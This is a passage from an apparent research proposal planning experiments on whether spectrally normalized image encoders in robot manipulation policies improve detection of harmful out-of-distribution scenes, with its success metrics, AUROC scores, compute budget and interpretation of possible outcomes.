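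Ten training runs per encoder, each with a different random seed, should be enough for a useful estimate. If success varies by 4 percentage points between runs and each policy is tested in 200 familiar scenes, researchers could estimate the difference between two encoders to within about 5 points at a success rate of 80%. Testing seven encoders on three tasks would take 210 training runs. At the speed Abyaneh and colleagues report for an ordinary U-Net policy, all 210 runs, at 300,000 steps each, would take about 1,440 hours on one GPU, or six days on ten.

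The main results would be task success in familiar scenes and the AUROC for separating harmful scenes from both familiar and harmless ones. The researchers should compute the same nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores for every encoder, both before and after averaging the features over the image, without scaling them to length one. They should also report success under each shift, false alarms at a fixed threshold, and training time. Running a monitor with a frozen general encoder on the same scenes would show whether constraining the policy offers anything a second network can't.

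The pattern across limits would matter more than any single comparison. If detection improved at a limit of 3 and success held steady, the constraint would be worth using even though the theory doesn't explain why it works. If detection improved only at limits below 1, and those limits reduced success at fitting the nut but not success with the can, the engineer would have to trade precision for better detection. If the architectural changes alone produced all the improvement, spectral normalization would be unnecessary.

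The results would not necessarily transfer to VLAs, whose pretrained transformers are much harder to constrain. Repeating the comparison on VLAs would also require pretraining a vision-language model under the constraint, which would take far more compute, so it makes sense to start with the small policies.
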